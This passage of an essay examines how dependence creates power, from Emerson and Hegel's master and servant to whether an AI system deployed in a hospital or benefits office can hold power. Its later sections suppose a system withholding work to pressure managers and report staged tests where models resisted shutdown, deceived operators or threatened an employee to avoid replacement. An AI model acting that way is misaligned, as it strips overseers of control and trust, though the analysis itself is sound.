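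Emerson also conceded that when a group depends on a member, the two variables, importance and scarcity, are "too intimately fused" to separate clearly. For example, it is hard to tell whether people value physicists above plumbers because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace. If scarcity affects how important something seems, as he thought, asking managers how important an AI system is will partly measure how hard it is to replace. Multiplying the two numbers, as in the hospital example, would then count scarcity twice.

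### When need becomes leverage

Weber's slaves, the electricity company and Mechanic's secretaries suggest four conditions for need to give somebody leverage:

1. Losing the thing would hurt the party that needs it.
2. That party cannot get it elsewhere at a bearable cost, in the time it would have.
3. A person or group can decide whether the party gets it, or on what terms.
4. Whoever decides could refuse without losing so much that the threat would be empty.

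Pfeffer and Salancik listed further conditions, but these concern whether an organisation gives in to a particular demand. For example, the organisation must know about the demand and be able to meet it, and the other side must be able to see whether it has. A vendor can have leverage for years before any of these conditions becomes relevant.

Electricity easily meets the first condition. A hospital with generators and fuel can replace the supply for some hours or days, so the second condition starts to hold when the fuel runs low. The third mostly fails where the law obliges the company to serve everyone at approved prices. The company can't threaten to cut off a hospital for criticising it in public, however much the hospital needs electricity. Where no such duty exists, as when one country buys power from another, the same need can give a supplier considerable leverage. A government that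 can change the duty also has some leverage.

An AI service can be much less necessary than electricity and still give its provider more leverage. The hospital in the example could run without the vendor's system, slowly and with more mistakes. But AI providers do not normally have a utility's duty to serve customers. Within its contract and the general law, the vendor may raise its price, retire the version the hospital uses, restrict what the system will do or close the account. Some providers have cut off access. The vendor also has many customers and would lose little if one left. A larger buyer would be in a better position. If a national health service provided half of the vendor's income, the vendor would meet the third condition and might fail the fourth.

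The third condition also changes if the hospital runs a model on its own machines that the developer has released for anyone to download. The staff may rely on this model just as heavily, and losing it would cause the same disorder, but the developer can no longer switch it off. The developer can still withhold the next version. Other leverage moves to whoever supplies and repairs the machines, and perhaps to the only clerk who knows how to restart them.

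## What does Hegel's master and servant show about relying on another's work?

The clerk who alone can restart the hospital's machines learned how by working on them, while the managers saw only the results. In a famous passage, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described a similar difference between a servant who works on things and a master who enjoys them. The passage takes up a few pages of his 1807 book, whose title is translated as either the *Phenomenology of Spirit* or *The Phenomenology of Mind*. Hegel's terms *Herr* and *Knecht* are translated as lord and bondsman, master and servant, or master and slave.

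People often cite the passage to show that masters secretly depend on those who serve them, which is roughly what Hegel says and fits Emerson's theory well. Hegel also argues that the master fails to get the respect he fought for, which Emerson's equations do not include.

### The fight and the surrender

Hegel starts from the idea that people can be fully conscious of themselves only if someone else acknowledges them. He calls this acknowledgement recognition. Natalia Juchniewicz, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, explains that the German word means "to be respected" and, more literally, to be different from others and accepted as such. Hegel thinks recognition has to be mutual. I can't produce another person's acknowledgement on my own, and it has value only if I acknowledge that person too.

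Stern (2012), in *Is Hegel's Master–Slave Dialectic a Refutation of Solipsism?*, explains why a person would look to other people for proof of their independence. Someone could try to prove it by using things up, but they would keep needing more things and so depend on a supply of them. Another person, unlike a loaf of bread, can submit and still be there afterwards.

Two people meet, each sure of their own freedom and unsure of the other's. They fight, each risking their life to show that they care about something more than staying alive. If one kills the other, the winner has proved nothing, because a dead person cannot recognise him. The fight has a lasting result only if one of them finds that life matters to him after all and gives in. He becomes the servant and the other becomes the master.

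Hegel calls the servant's attachment to life his "chain", because the master controls him through it. The master also uses the servant to get what he wants from things. Someone has to plough the field before anyone can eat, and the master leaves that work to the servant and keeps the enjoyment for himself.

The master also gets recognition of a kind. The servant treats himself as unimportant and does what the master wants, so the servant's actions are really the master's. But the master doesn't treat himself as unimportant, and the servant cannot treat the master that way. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The master wanted an independent person to confirm his own independence, but by winning he made the only available person dependent.

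### What the servant gets from working

In Hegel's account, the servant has two things that the master lacks. One is the memory of having feared for his very existence. Hegel thinks that this fear shook everything the servant had taken to be fixed, and loosened his hold on particular things. The other is work. When the master eats a meal, his satisfaction ends with the meal. The servant has to hold back his own desires and shape something, and if he makes a table, the table remains. He can see in it that he is more than a tool, and Hegel writes that he discovers "a mind of his own" in labour that seemed to express only another person's ideas.

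Hegel insists that the servant needs both fear and work. His fear stays inside him unless he works, and work without deep fear produces only stubbornness, or a cleverness that masters some things but doesn't change his general outlook.

Hegel describes a reversal in which lordship turns out to be the opposite of what it wanted to be and servitude changes into real independence. By the last paragraph of the passage the servant has become aware of himself, but he is still a servant and nobody has freed him. Many readers go well beyond this and conclude that the servant wins. Hyppolite (1973), in *Studies on Marx and Hegel*, wrote that the slave who works ends up dominating the master. The philosopher Robert Solomon denied that the passage is about freedom at all. Stern disagrees, and takes Hegel to be attacking the idea that other people's existence limits our freedom. On Stern's reading, we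 can be free only by recognising others as our equals.

Much of the passage's fame comes from Alexandre Kojève, who held a seminar on the book in Paris in the 1930s. He read Hegel through Marx and Heidegger and influenced many leading French intellectuals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève*. Kojève (1969), in *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, argued that the wish for others to accept our value as their own makes us human, and that people will risk their lives for that acceptance. A master whom only a slave recognises has therefore gained nothing he wanted, and *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* quotes Kojève calling mastery "an existential impasse". Arthur (1983) points out that Kojève moved the master and servant to the centre of the whole book, in a partly Marxist reading. Arthur also traces to Jean-Paul Sartre the common belief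 that the passage deeply influenced Marx. Sartre asserted this in 1943 without explaining how he knew.

### Needing the work and needing the respect

Hegel claims that the master relies on the servant's labour and, separately, that the master needs recognition but the servant's is worthless to him.

The labour claim fits directly into Emerson's terms, since the master depends on the servant for food and furniture. Hegel doesn't discuss how easily the master could find another servant, so we can't tell from the passage how dependent the master is. Hegel also doesn't say that the master forgets how to work, though this is a natural addition. If the master does forget, he is in the same position as the hospital after its nurses have retired.

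Even then the master would normally remain more powerful, as the owners of Weber's slaves did, because the servant's life depends on him. The servant's labour would therefore give him some power over the master without reversing the relation.

The recognition claim is harder to translate. Emerson agreed that people can depend on one another for recognition, and he listed "ego-support" alongside oil as something one party may control and another may value. He also thought that the weaker side could gain some power by giving the stronger side status, since many people value status highly and it is easy to give. For example, a king who comes to prefer one courtier's flattery becomes a little more dependent on that courtier.

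Hegel's objection would be that praise from someone who dares not withhold it isn't worth having. Emerson has no way of expressing this. In his theory, A's power over B does not affect how much A values what B gives. An invented rule shows what one would have to add. Suppose the master would value a free person's respect at 8, and discounts it by the other person's dependence on him, measured out of 10:

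$$V = 8 \times \left(1 - \frac{D_{sm}}{10}\right)$$

Respect from a neighbour whose dependence on the master is 2 is worth 6.4 to him, while respect from a servant whose dependence is 10 is worth nothing. If something like this holds, flattery stops giving power to the weakest people, who could use it most.

Emerson could answer that many powerful people enjoy flattery from subordinates, and that a person's dependence comes from what they want, whether or not it is worth wanting. That seems right about dependence. But Hegel's claim is about whether the master has the standing he believes he has, and a tyrant can enjoy flattery while being wrong about his standing.

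### A master who only wants the work

In *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, the Durham University philosopher Joe Saunders examines the claim that Hegel's master defeats himself. Stephen Houlgate, a leading commentator on Hegel, argues that mastery depends on the servant because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. Saunders thinks this is true only in a very weak sense of "depends". Someone who regularly throws litter into another person's garden depends on the owner for the garden, but the owner would get little comfort from pointing that out.

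Emerson's theory helps explain why the weak sense implies so little. Anyone with power needs, by definition, someone to have it over, but that need gives the other party no leverage unless the powerful one cares whether the relationship continues.

Houlgate and Stern have a better answer, that the master relies on the servant to deal with the material world for him. Saunders accepts that this is more than the litter-thrower's dependence, but he wonders in a footnote whether the master could do the work himself and merely prefers not to. If he could, Emerson too would say that the master depends on the servant only a little, because his own effort is an alternative. Saunders adds that a master might know he relies on servants and not mind.

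Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer from Martinique, objected in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that the colonial master differs from Hegel's. The colonial master laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants the slave's work rather than his recognition, so he can't be disappointed if that recognition is worthless. The Hegel scholar Allen Wood concedes that domination increases what the master can do and removes obstacles to getting what he wants, and that Hegel's argument gives the master no reason to prefer another kind of freedom.

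One defence of Hegel is that he is describing an early, immature form of self-consciousness and never meant to refute every slave owner. Saunders thinks there is some truth in this, but it makes the result much less impressive, since most of the passage's appeal lies in the hope that domination as such defeats itself. Wood offers a bolder defence, that a person who wants to dominate others has an inadequate idea of what he is as a human being. Saunders asks what kind of inadequacy this is. If it means only that the master is a poor example of a human being, he may still be an excellent example of a bully, and he needs a reason to care about the difference. If it means that he ought to be something better, the argument rests on a moral claim rather than on Hegel's story about self-defeat.

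Wood also describes masters who get recognition from one another. Members of a privileged race or class can treat each other as persons and everyone else as nonpersons. Robert Brandom compared Hegel's master to a celebrity who despises his fans. Their admiration makes him a celebrity, so his low opinion of them becomes a low opinion of himself. Saunders replies that this celebrity might meet another celebrity, and they could look down on the fans together.

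Such masters would still rely on their servants and on each other, so none of them would be completely independent. But this defends Hegel only against people who wanted complete independence. Jonny Thakkar, in an article that Saunders discusses, allows that masters in a club may have all the esteem and safety they want. But he argues that without mutual recognition a master cannot be a genuine authority for the servant, and so cannot know himself to be one. Thakkar admits that a Hegelian must then show why anyone should value that kind of authority.

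Saunders concludes that the master's main fault is that he dominates someone. He holds that slavery was wrong because it failed to respect human beings, and that whether it was profitable is a separate question.

Fanon's objection and the club of masters both count against the recognition claim but leave the labour claim mostly intact. Fanon's master, who wants only work from his servant, fits Emerson's theory. The club gives each master a second source of esteem, but he still needs his own servant to plough his fields unless the members lend one another servants, which makes each servant easier to replace.

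Stephen Cunniff, writing in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, rejects both of the usual explanations of the master's failure and goes back to Aristotle's idea of the slave as a "living tool". In his reading, the master makes complete control over such a tool his highest goal, so he values most something he also regards as a mere means. Like King Midas, he gets his wish in a form he cannot use. If Cunniff is right, the argument applies to people who seek control for its own sake, but not to those who only want a task done.

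### Masters of machines

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, applied Hegel's passage to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). In response to warnings that robots and AI will enslave people, he argued that the bigger problem is that people will remain masters, and automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and automated.

Vulnerability here is close to Emerson's dependence: people who hand their work to machines come to need the machines. Alienation has more to do with what Hegel's servant gains and his master misses. Coeckelbergh treats work as mixing one's labour with nature. In this sense, someone who only monitors a machine isn't working, but someone who repairs it is, and gains practical know-how by doing so. The automated master is easiest to picture as a supervisor whose own part has become mechanical, such as a ward manager who approves every ranking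 the system proposes.

Coeckelbergh also discusses machines that people operate themselves. A surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot still performs most of the action, and so is less cut off from the patient's body than someone who hands over the whole operation to a machine. Someone who explores another planet through a robot may even get closer to something that nobody could otherwise reach. He thinks that some alienation may remain in such cases, and that the people involved still depend heavily on the technology.

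The surgeon's case shows that alienation and dependence don't always occur together. She is still directly involved in the work but would be helpless if the robot failed during an operation. A household with a dishwasher has given up almost all the work of washing dishes but could wash them by hand tonight. A master's loss of contact with the work gives someone else leverage only where people have to do the work to stay able to do it. That is true of the nurses who sorted patients, but researchers have to measure how much skill people lose in each kind of work.

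The definition of work is also open to question. It suits carpentry better than a hospital desk, where it is unclear what counts as the nature that staff mix their labour with. A nurse who examines each patient before looking at the system's ranking, and investigates when her assessment differs from it, is only supervising in Coeckelbergh's sense, but she probably keeps much of her judgement. A nurse with the same job title and the same system who looks at the ranking first and clicks to accept it probably keeps less.

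Coeckelbergh then questioned his own argument and the language of masters and slaves behind it. He objected to the assumptions behind this language about how people relate to technology, but thought it does draw attention to relations among people, including who gains power from automation and who loses a job. Others had used the language with fewer reservations, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson in a 2010 chapter he cites, *Robots should be slaves*.

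*Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of how people design social machines, includes a harsher criticism, that a machine built to be wholly subservient invokes histories of slavery and colonialism and makes such relations look legitimate. The study builds on Kate Darling's suggestion that people who mistreat humanlike machines may learn to treat other people with less empathy. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the moral objection to the vocabulary doesn't depend entirely on the answer.

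The vocabulary is also faulty because it covers only two parties, the master and the servant, while the hospital's case includes a third, the vendor. The hospital looks like a master because it gives its system orders all day, but it more or less rents that system from the vendor, which decides how the system behaves and can replace it overnight.

### A servant that may want no recognition

Some of Hegel's story needs two minds. In Stern's example, if a lion and I both want to drink from a pool, one of us may end up dead, but neither of us is trying to prove anything to the other. Hegel's fighters risk their lives to prove their freedom, which would be pointless if they took their opponent to be a robot or an animal without a self. A user who gives orders to an AI system hasn't defeated it in such a fight. Unless the system has a self that wants recognition, there is no fight, no surrender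 from fear of death, and no disappointed victor.

*The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016) argues instead that a technological object can occupy the place of Hegel's "other". It cites soldiers who named their robots, protected them and even risked their lives to save them, which is good evidence that people can treat machines as companions. But Hegel held that recognition by one side alone achieves nothing, and the soldiers' devotion does not show whether the robots acknowledged them.

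Stern's point concerns what the fighter believes about his opponent, and that belief can be wrong. Someone who thinks that a chatbot understands and admires them may feel recognised by it. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), on AI in teaching and research, deals with this kind of simulated recognition. By Hegel's standard, the chatbot's admiration would be worth even less than the servant's, because the servant at least had a view of his own, even if he hid it. Even so, in Emerson's terms, someone who values the chatbot's approval and gets little approval elsewhere depends on the service for it, which gives the company that runs it some leverage.

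Most people who use AI at work are more like Fanon's master, since they want work done, such as writing a report or sorting patients. The labour claim applies fully to them, whether or not the machine has any inner life.

The servant's education through work applies less neatly to AI systems. Training by developers may make a system better at a task, but Hegel wouldn't have called this gaining a mind of one's own. He thought that required the fear of death as well as work, and that skill without such fear was only cleverness within a certain range. The requirement of fear is hard to defend even for people, since many seem to find themselves in their work without ever having been terrified. His simpler observation, that people learn from shaping things and not from consuming them, applies to the people around an AI system. If a vendor's engineers study the system's mistakes at a hundred hospitals,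 they learn some of what nurses used to learn on the ward, and the clerk who repairs the link to the patient records learns a little too.

In Hegel's story the servant does the work, learns from it and is the person the master needs. In the hospital the system does the sorting, other people learn from its failures, and the vendor controls whether the hospital can keep using it. Hegel's servant could also have stopped working, however dangerous that would have been, and any power he had from the master's need for his labour depended on his being able to stop.

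## Can an AI system itself hold power over those who rely on it?

If an office cannot manage without its AI system, does the system have power over the office, or do only the people who make and run it? An AI system usually stops working because something has broken, and unlike Hegel's servant, it could not set terms for starting again.

Emerson's 1962 paper does not settle whether an AI system can hold power. He wrote that an actor can be a person or a group, which seems to exclude software, but he was thinking about relations within and between groups, not machines. Things such as oil appear in his theory, but never as a party with power.

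Emerson's point that power shows only when its holder makes a demand can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a holder of power must at least be able to want something, even if it never asks for it. On a loose reading, power depends only on how much the dependent party would put up with to keep what it relies on, and that can be a great deal even if the thing it relies on cannot want anything. His remark that two people who badly need each other may be controlled by the relation itself goes further, because it attributes control to something that is neither a person nor a group.

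In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), the philosopher Arash Abizadeh gives a reason to prefer something close to the strict reading. He defines an agent's power as the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. A man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar and is robbed has helped cause the robbery, but he hasn't exercised power, because he didn't want to be robbed. An undercover police officer who does the same thing to catch a known mugger has exercised power. The test of whether someone has power over an outcome is whether it would come about if they favoured it.

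This test allows for power that its holder dislikes. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. Abizadeh also thinks a holder need not demand anything. In his example, a mafia boss's men kill a troublesome police officer without telling the boss, because they know he would want it. A holder therefore needs preferences more than it needs to express them. If an AI system has no preferences, the question of what would happen if it got its way has no answer, so its case differs from that of Mill, who had power and declined to use it.

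### A benefits office

An invented case helps compare the main views. An office receives 1,000 claims for housing support each week. An AI system supplied by a vendor reads every claim, decides whether to pay, and sets the amount. The office once had 50 assessors, who each handled 20 claims a week. Only 10 are left, so without the system the office could decide 200 claims a week, and the backlog would grow by 800 a week, reaching 4,000 after five weeks.

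Claimants depend on the office for money they need and cannot get elsewhere, and the office depends on the AI system. Staff may overrule any single decision, but they seldom have time to look at one.

### Power that belongs to the controllers

The most straightforward view is that people exercise power through the system. The government writes the rules on who qualifies for housing support, the manager chooses to act on the system's decisions, and the vendor can change the system or withdraw it. When a claimant loses her support, one or more of them has taken it from her.

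Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that an AI system could hold power without understanding anything, because its outputs acquire authority when organisations delegate decisions to it and make rules about following those outputs. This fits Emerson's view of authority as power that a group attaches to a role. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the professor's side. In the same way, staff carry out the benefits system's decisions on claims because the office and the law stand behind them, but they would report an instruction unrelated to their work as a fault.

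The view also has support from republican political theory, which holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door". As with power in Emerson's theory, a doorkeeper has power even while the door stays open. The vendor has this kind of power over the office even if it never threatens to withdraw the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, and Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master".

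In practice, if an office tells a claimant that the system decided against her, she has nobody to hold responsible. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that AI systems can hide who is in control, since providers may keep more influence than they publicly admit while operators take too much of the blame. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that AI can change power relations among people without acting independently, even when it works exactly as its operators intend.

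*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* contrasts an AI that can function without the user's memory with a user who increasingly cannot manage the relationship without the AI's memory. The company that stores the memories holds the resulting power, not the AI, though this is easy to overlook when the human and the AI are described as partners.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that the controllers can control the system. Suppose the vendor cannot explain why the system turns down certain claims, and every attempt to correct it creates new mistakes. The vendor and the manager may still be to blame for using it, but they aren't getting what they want from it.

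### The system as a holder of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They say this claim is about how the systems function and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or a person. On their account, we came to treat companies and states as actors because people had to negotiate with them, regulate them and put up with them, not because anyone thought they had minds.

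Under one proposed test, something functions as an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. Markets and cultures fail this test because they are not organised entities with identifiable outputs. The benefits system seems to pass. Claimants learn to word their forms to suit it, staff treat its outputs as decisions, and the office cannot work around it with only 10 assessors left.

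Judged by how people treat it, a traffic light would seem to hold power too. Drivers plan around it, treat red as an instruction and cannot safely ignore it, yet most of us would say that the power belongs to the city. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that a city engineer knows exactly why the light is red, whereas nobody fully understands how an advanced AI system reaches its outputs. They list this opacity among the qualities that make AI an actor, along with its hidden value judgements, its use of information from huge populations, and the difficulty of removing it once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around it. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from how others treat the system to whether anybody controls it.

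Their own examples are mixed on that point. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, then went back to teachers' assessments after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions paused parts of a system that had wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. These systems did a good deal of harm, and the department's frontline staff relied on outputs they couldn't explain. But people were able to withdraw or pause each system, though the authors say the fraud system's logic remains part of how the department works.

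Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also concede that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", meaning it comes from the people and institutions that rely on AI. That alone wouldn't rule out power, since an occupying army can hold power by force without any legitimacy. But the benefits system has no force or money of its own, and it affects claimants only as long as the office carries out the system's decisions.

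### Lazar's test

Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that Alice has power over Bob only if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. She can do this by affecting how well his life goes, changing his options, or influencing what he believes and wants. If she wants his company's secrets, she might threaten to have his arm broken, or show him evidence that publishing them would benefit society. This idea of power is broader than Emerson's. Bob would lose nothing by ignoring the evidence, so it gives Alice no leverage over him, but if it persuades him, she has still used power in Lazar's sense.

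Lazar then asks whether a computer system could be in Alice's position. If it only applies rules that people wrote in advance, it may be just a tool, and the people who put it in place have the power. But a system "very likely" has power over someone if it can affect them substantially, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks this is most plausible when a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and when it works too fast and on too large a scale for people to control. A system need not be conscious or a moral agent to have such power. Some versions of the benefits system would meet all three conditions and others would not.

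| The benefits system | Could it do otherwise? | Does anyone effectively control it? | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies rules written by the government | No | Yes, the government | The government |
| Has learned from past cases, and the vendor checks and corrects it every week | Arguably | Yes, the vendor | The vendor |
| Has learned from past cases, and nobody can find or correct its mistakes before the office acts on them | Arguably | No | The system |

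It is hard to say what "could do otherwise" means for a model that has learned from past cases. If it means only that the model might have produced a different output, a dice roll would also qualify. If it means that the model responds to reasons, or chooses between options based on some goal, the third version of the benefits system may not qualify.

Lazar says ChatGPT and Claude seem "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. This is less clear by his own test, since the companies that run them can retrain or withdraw them. He also describes companies using such models to govern users, for example by making them refuse to produce certain images. Perhaps who has control depends on which part of the model's behavior we consider. A company may control what its model generally does and refuses to do, while no employee controls or even sees a particular answer to a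 user. The company and the model could then both have power over the same person in different matters.

His account therefore supports both the view that controllers have the power and the view that a system can have it. It also helps explain why automation can give controllers more power. When 50 assessors decided claims, their prejudices and mistakes differed, and no single person could tilt all the decisions. Now whoever adjusts the system can change 1,000 decisions a week. Lazar makes the same point about COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker's choice of one definition of fairness over another affected thousands of cases in many jurisdictions.

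### Power that nobody holds

Lazar sets aside the idea that social structures have power over people. He doesn't claim to refute it, but he thinks that agents ultimately exercise all power and that other concepts can describe what structures do to people. Others disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one argument to nineteenth-century labour reformers, who saw that workers without land or tools had to work for some boss. Such a worker was unfree even before choosing a boss, and no particular boss had made him so. A modern version concerns warehouse workers who cannot contest the decisions of software that sets their workloads and cuts their hours.

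The benefits office could have reached its present state without anyone choosing it. The government cut the budget, managers stopped replacing assessors who retired, the vendor moved the records into a format that only its system can read, and claimants got used to applying online. If the vendor then went bankrupt and the system kept running on the office's own machines, no company could raise the price or withdraw the service. The staff would still have to do what the system was built to do, in the way it does it. A new manager would be in the same position, so blaming the current one personally would miss most of the explanation.

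One reply is that agents dominate people *through* structures, which are sources of power but don't hold it. The government could still pay for new assessors, so it has some power over the office even in the bankruptcy version. The encyclopedia also points out that we say only metaphorically that the weather dominates us. Defenders of structural power can answer that people made the rules and institutions and could change them, so it makes sense to call them unjust, while it doesn't make sense to call the weather unjust.

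Emerson's remark about being controlled by the relation offers less support than it first appears to. He was writing about pairs, such as Leopold and Loeb, in which each person may have great power over the other, so the relation has two holders of power.

Suppose criminals break into the bankrupt vendor's old system, lock it, and demand money. The office may well pay. It depends on the system no more than it did before the break-in, yet the criminals now have leverage over it. The people who emphasise the arrangement are right that the office was already vulnerable, even if nobody intended it to be. But if we say the arrangement already had power over the office, it becomes harder to say what the criminals gained. It seems clearer to say that the office had a dependence that nobody could exploit until the criminals broke in.

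### If the system can refuse

The benefits system already refuses claims, but refusing the office's orders would be different. If the manager told it to suspend every claim from one district, for example, it might decline because the order would break the law. The office has too few assessors to suspend the claims easily by hand, so the manager would give up.

If the vendor trained the system to decline such orders, and could have trained it to accept them, the vendor exercises power through the refusal. The vendor may not know about the order, just as a legislator doesn't know about every crime a law prevents. If the vendor neither intended nor expected the refusal and cannot remove it, the system comes closer to passing Lazar's test.

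A system that refuses one of a manager's orders gains little leverage in Emerson's sense if nothing the manager offers will change its refusal. To get something in return for its work, it would have to make that work depend on what the manager does. It would have more leverage, for example, if it stopped processing all claims until the manager cancelled the order, because insisting on the order could then leave 800 claims a week undecided.

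### If the system pursues aims

A system may have power even if people gave it its goal. Abizadeh describes a tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's instructions, not about what happens to his subjects. The tyrant still exercises immense power over them, and so would a senior civil servant who cared only about following the correct procedure. If the benefits system has anything like the tyrant's attachment to following instructions, it could have power over claimants while the vendor has power over it. It is harder to establish whether the system has such an attachment than whether it follows instructions, since a pocket calculator also follows instructions.

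Suppose the office tells its system to pay every valid claim within five days, and the system asks for access to claimants' bank records so that it can work faster. The managers dislike the idea and refuse. If the system keeps working at its usual speed, they lose only the improvement. If it slows down until they agree, and they agree because they fear the backlog, it has overcome their resistance by withholding something they depend on. That would satisfy even the strict reading of Emerson, except that he limits actors to persons and groups. The vendor could remove the behaviour if it noticed it and had an incentive to.

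In staged tests published in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with a shutdown, deceived their operators or threatened a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. This is evidence that models can act against the wishes of the people in charge to stay in use, so we can't assume that an AI system will never make a demand. It doesn't show that the models want to survive in the way that people do, or that they would behave like this in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that they had leverage from anyone's reliance on their work, since a threat to reveal an employee's secret works equally well whether or not the company needs the model.

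*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) takes the possibility further with a mathematical model in which the AI is a bargaining party that has its own interests and doesn't care about people. People have two sources of leverage over it, one of which is its dependence on what they supply. They end up better off than their baseline only if the two together exceed the share they need. If they needed a share of 0.3, for example, and the AI's dependence gave them 0.2, the other source would have to provide more than 0.1. The leverage from dependence disappears once the AI needs nothing from people, and an AI with enough bargaining power gives them only enough to keep them doing what they are doing.

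The model assumes that an AI has aims and bargains for them, and it describes what follows. The benefits system in its ordinary form needs electricity, data and repairs to run, but it has nothing to gain from them. In Emerson's terms, it has no "motivational investment" in anything the office provides. His equations would then give the office no power over the system, which makes little sense when the office can rewrite the system's instructions. The equations work better with the vendor as the other party, because the vendor wants to be paid.

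### If nobody can afford to switch the system off

The manager of the benefits office can switch the system off, and doing so for a day would do little harm. At 200 claims a day, the remaining assessors could decide 40, and the system could deal with the other 160 when it came back. To switch it off for good, the office would first have to hire and train 40 people. So the manager can stop the system for a day but has much less control over whether the office keeps using it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list kill switches among the ways in which a state can check AI, but a kill switch is a weak check when shutting down the system would leave thousands of people without money for rent.

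The high cost of losing the system doesn't by itself give the system power. If the system has no aims and never withholds its work, the cost gives leverage to the vendor, or to anyone else who could turn it off. The cost also limits what the manager can do about mistakes. She may know that the system wrongly rejects 3 claims in every 100 and keep it running because the alternative is worse. At 1,000 claims a week, that comes to 1,560 wrong rejections a year. These mistakes harm claimants even though nobody has used the manager's dependence to demand anything.

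If the system does have aims and can withhold its work, its power depends heavily on how much the office would lose by switching it off. An office with 50 assessors on hand could ignore the system's threats, but the same threats would be serious in an office with 10. A system can therefore gain power without becoming more capable, as the hospital's vendor did when the nurses retired.

It also matters who can switch the system off. If the vendor can replace the model within an hour at little cost to itself, the office has lost control but the system is still under someone's control. The case is harder if the vendor has the code, the government has the money for new staff, and the office has the claimants' records, so that they could replace the system only by acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem, in which the students in a classroom could drive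 their professor out if they all tried, but normally no student can expect the others to join in, so the professor has little to fear. Lovett contrasts such a merely possible team with a "latent" one, whose members have already solved the problem of coordinating or are about to. If the vendor, the government and the office have agreed who does what and have practised running without the system, they have effective control over it even though none of them could replace it alone. If they have only assumed that they could cooperate, a system that began to make demands might get some of what it asked for before they organised.

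## Who gains power when an AI system deals with an organisation's uncertainty?

Adopting an AI system changes whom people in an organisation rely on, whether or not the system can hold power itself. At the benefits office, the assessors used to be the ones who could settle a difficult claim. Once the system decides, staff with a question go to whoever can explain or correct its decisions, and that person may never have assessed a claim. Sociologists studied such shifts in factories and offices long before AI, and several concluded that power goes to people who can deal with something unpredictable on everyone else's behalf.

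### The machines that kept breaking down

The best-known case is the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of the state tobacco monopoly, published in 1964. Rules covered almost everything there. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his book, Crozier explains that promotion between the main categories of staff depended on competitive examinations, and that seniority decided who got which job within a category. A supervisor who can neither reward good work nor penalise bad work has little hold over anyone. The workers had no hold over the supervisor either, because the rules fixed their tasks in advance, and Crozier thought this arrangement protected everyone from everyone else.

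But the machines still broke down, often and for reasons nobody understood. According to a case study from Université Paris-Saclay, each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers. They were highly skilled and had to pass difficult trade tests to get the job, whereas production workers moved between posts by seniority. When a machine stopped, the production workers and the head of the workshop needed a maintenance worker to restart it. *Theorising organisational power and politics* (Clark, 1978), a critical review of this research, describes how the maintenance workers drew great strength from this position, although the formal structure gave them none.

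Crozier's general claim was that a second set of power relations, parallel to the official one, develops around whatever uncertainty the rules leave. He also thought that people who control this uncertainty have reasons to protect their position. In a passage reproduced on Cahier de Prépa, a French website for students, he describes individuals and groups trying to make themselves indispensable by keeping their arrangements secret and the basis of their power out of other people's reach. A maintenance worker who wrote a clear repair manual would have given up some of his power.

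An organisation that uses AI to make most of its work predictable may end up in a similar position to the tobacco monopoly. Its staff will have less discretion over ordinary cases, and the few who can handle what the system gets wrong will matter more. Managers may then respond to the system's mistakes by tightening the rules. Crozier thought this was typical of bureaucracies, where a rule's failure creates pressure for a more complete and binding one. He pointed out that central decision-makers don't know the problems first-hand, and that the staff who do lack the authority to act on what they know.

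Rules never cover everything, however. French public employees sometimes protested by following every regulation to the letter, which slowed work until it nearly stopped. Staff who run an AI system could do something similar by passing on all its output unchanged, including obvious nonsense.

### What Hickson and his colleagues added

The sociologist David Hickson learned of Crozier's idea from a footnote in an American textbook, he recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989). He was setting up a research team at the University of Alberta and proposed that it develop and test the idea. The team also took ideas from Joan Woodward and from David Mechanic, whose work on the power of junior staff came up earlier. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) set out the resulting theory.

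Their theory is meant to explain why some departments have more influence than others of equal formal rank. They call something a contingency if one department needs it for its work and another department's work affects it. For example, production needs running machines, which depend on maintenance. A department gains power by controlling contingencies that are strategic for others, and whether it does so depends on three things.

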